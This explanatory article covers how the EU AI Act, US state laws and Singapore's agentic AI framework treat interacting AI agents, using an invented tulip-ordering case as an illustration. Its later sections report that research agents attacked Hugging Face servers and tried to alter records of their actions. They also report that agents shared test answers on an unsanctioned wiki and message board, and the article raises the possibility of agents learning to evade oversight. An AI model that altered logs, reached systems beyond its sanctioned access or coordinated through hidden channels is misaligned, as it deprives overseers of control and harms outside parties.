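| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Providers of the most capable models | August 2025 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | System provider | August 2026 |
| Human oversight and logs for listed high-risk uses | System provider and deployer | December 2027 |
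| The same for AI in certain regulated products | System provider and deployer | August 2028 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them this year, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirms. The Commission has been able to demand access to the most capable models since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

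Providers of these models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes that the tendencies that need evaluation include collusion and miscoordination, and that the safety measures include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents". This is probably the closest that the EU rules come to addressing how agents behave with each other. But a provider can't test its model with every agent it will interact with, and Flint and colleagues found that tests of a single agent don't predict what a group will do.

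The code also requires a provider to decide who inside the company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the controls work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these people need adequate resources, including access to information. The OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response lacked such access in July, when they didn't know that the agents had a message board. But the rule doesn't divide responsibility between companies whose agents work together.

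The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI doesn't apply to an agent that talks only to other machines, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes.

### What human oversight means in Article 14

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

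These duties make a system much easier to observe and understand, but they do less to address speed. A stop button can halt a bank's agent, but it doesn't recall the requests the agent has already sent to other companies.

Most work that agents do for one another also falls outside Article 14. The list of high-risk uses covers only certain uses within eight areas, such as employment, policing and access to essential services. Screening job applicants is on the list, but ordering stock, booking flights and setting petrol prices aren't. The classification depends on what the agent is for, so acting without supervision doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, and a company can't take an agent off the list by having an employee approve its decisions.

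If a provider markets a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests that the agent is suitable for them.

### When several agents count as one system

The draft guidelines also address agents that work together. Suppose a bank uses three agents for personal loans. One summarises the applicant's accounts, another calculates a credit score and the third drafts the decision. The first agent might be exempt from the high-risk rules if the bank could present its work as preparatory. But the European Commission would assess all three as a single system, because together they influence a decision about a person. It explicitly applies this approach to agents that coordinate through linked actions,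 if the combination is intended for a high-risk purpose.

This works well if the bank or a supplier assembled the three agents for lending. The outcome is less clear if the bank's agent finds the other two in a registry, because a system's provider defines its intended purpose and perhaps nobody intended this combination. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes an agent's purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk. It is an open question whether a bank has done so when its agent chose the partners. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain. The present draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

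### Standards and commitments in the United States

The US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on AI agents on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. The identity project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can use existing standards to authenticate agents and limit their permissions. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such work isn't binding but often influences regulators and government purchasing. A company could therefore follow NIST's standards because its customers require them.

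State laws are binding, but they cover only the developers of the largest models. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

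President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. Newsday reports that developers can decline. In September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies were still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor with access to internal records might well find an unsanctioned message board, but only at the six signatories.

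### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, it added a section on risks from multiple agents. The framework covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion, the same three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe. IMDA also warns that testing gets harder when agents operate across organisations, because neither organisation can see inside the other's system.

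IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do. It recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. IMDA also suggests checking the reviewers, because one who almost never rejects a request, or who answers within seconds, may have stopped reading the requests.

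One of its examples is the software company Dayos, which sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer decides. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention, but Dayos controls the whole process and couldn't sort another company's requests this way.

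For work with outside parties, IMDA recommends using contracts that set out each party's obligations and choosing products that log agents' tool calls. The original version of IMDA's framework recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and preventing users from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

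### Twenty-four pallets of tulips

An invented case shows how these rules apply to ordinary business. A garden centre in Austria, a bulb grower in the Netherlands and a haulier each run an agent. In September, the garden centre's agent finds the grower's agent in a registry and orders two pallets of tulip bulbs at 1,000 euros each. The grower's agent books transport with the haulier's agent, which offers a low price because it waits until it has 24 pallets, enough to fill a lorry.

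That evening, the garden centre's agent detects that nothing has left the Netherlands. It treats the order as failed and places it again, and does so every evening. On the eleventh evening, the twelfth order fills the lorry, which leaves for Austria with 24 pallets. The garden centre can sell two of them, and the other 22, worth 22,000 euros, rot.

The garden centre's log shows an order that failed eleven times and then succeeded. The grower's log shows twelve valid orders from one customer, and the haulier's log shows a full lorry. Only someone with all three logs can see that the wait for a full lorry caused the garden centre to keep repeating its order until the lorry was full.

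The AI Act didn't require any of the companies to have a person oversee the orders. Ordering bulbs isn't a high-risk use, so that won't change in December 2027. The companies that trained the agents' models may have to assess systemic risks, but this loss is far too small to be one. Following IMDA's guidance would probably have prevented the loss, because a second identical order within a day is unusual enough to send to a person. But the guidance isn't binding in Austria or anywhere else.

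The Act also didn't require the three companies to record what their agents did. Tax and accounting rules make them keep orders and invoices, but these records don't show why an agent ordered again. To reconstruct what happened, the garden centre needs the other companies' logs, and it may have to go to court to get them. No company had to report the loss to a regulator either. Even for a high-risk system, the Act's reporting duty covers only serious incidents, such as deaths, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property.

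The garden centre will probably have to pay, at least at first, because it gave its agent the power to order and the grower delivered what the agent asked for. Dziennik.pl's *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości. Kto odpowie za błąd?* (roughly, "An AI agent buys, books and sends messages by itself. Who answers for a mistake?") explains that a company's internal ban on an action may not protect it from outsiders' claims if the agent could still take that action. So the garden centre might still have to pay even if it shows that it had told its agent never to order more than five pallets.

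The buyer's best defence may be that the grower should have noticed the mistake. Many legal systems let a buyer cancel an order for this reason, but the rule is hard to apply when only software saw the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority considered what the programmer knew or believed from the writing of the program until the trades. The trades stood because the programmer hadn't known that the other side would be mistaken. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the rule it follows for duplicate orders.

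The garden centre could also sue the haulier or the supplier of its own agent, but it would have to prove that one of them was at fault or broke a contract. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and make some claims easier to prove, but they protect people and would not cover a company's lost stock. The Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

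### Do the laws examine the wrong thing?

Critics argue that the law covers each model or system separately, while some harm arises from interactions between them. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the EU's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents assumes one system, one event and one cause. They want it to cover incidents that arise from interaction, such as the rise in German petrol prices after stations adopted pricing software. In the tulip case, nobody could give a good answer on a form that asked which system had failed, since each agent did something reasonable.

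Other critics think the Act is poorly suited even to single agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, note that only model providers must address misuse, while those who build agents on the models have only general cybersecurity duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, may learn to evade oversight. It also identifies transparency along a chain of several parties as a challenge. The person who oversees one agent under Article 14 may have no right to see what the next agent did.

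The usual reply is that companies are already liable for what they deploy. Because of that liability, the grower knows whom to bill without having to work out what the three agents jointly intended, and the garden centre now has a strong reason to add a check for duplicate orders. New rules for every interaction would also burden the many agents that order bulbs without trouble.

But liability prevents harm only if it falls on somebody who can prevent the harm cheaply. Suppose a loss like this has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is 220 euros, and a check for duplicates costs 100 euros a year. If the garden centre bears the whole loss, it will buy the check. If a court would split the loss equally among the three companies, each expects to lose about 73 euros, and none will spend 100 alone, even though the check would save them 120 euros in total. They could agree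 to share the cost, but their agents connected automatically, so the companies never discussed it.

Liability works least well when the victim can't identify who caused the harm, or when no single loss is worth a lawsuit. Hugging Face didn't know for a week whose agents had attacked it. A driver who pays 2 euros more for a tank of petrol won't sue, and competition law may not help if there was no agreement behind the pricing programs' behavior. Liability is a reasonable answer in the tulip case, but these other cases need something more, such as a duty to keep logs that investigators can combine.

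### Inquiries after the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 have so far led to inquiries rather than rules about how agents may interact. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but according to Axios that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

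European officials maintain that the existing rules are enough, but *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the regulators' powers extend. One difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, in what OpenAI had meant to be an isolated test. It is unclear whether such a test loses the exemption when the agents reach real servers by accident.

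After the discovery of the German wiki, Alex Bores asked whether companies should have to disclose such activity. California already requires companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their actions, so a lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The wiki probably doesn't qualify, because agents mostly used it to exchange links and test answers.

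A broader duty would have helped the wiki's moderator, who deleted the agents' pages as spam without knowing where they came from. It would need a threshold, because agents leave one another notes often enough that a rule covering every unexpected message would overwhelm the regulator with reports. It might be better to require a report when agents have used a channel their operator didn't provide and have reached someone else's system. The wiki case and the Hugging Face attack both meet that test, and an operator can apply it without deciding what the agents intended.
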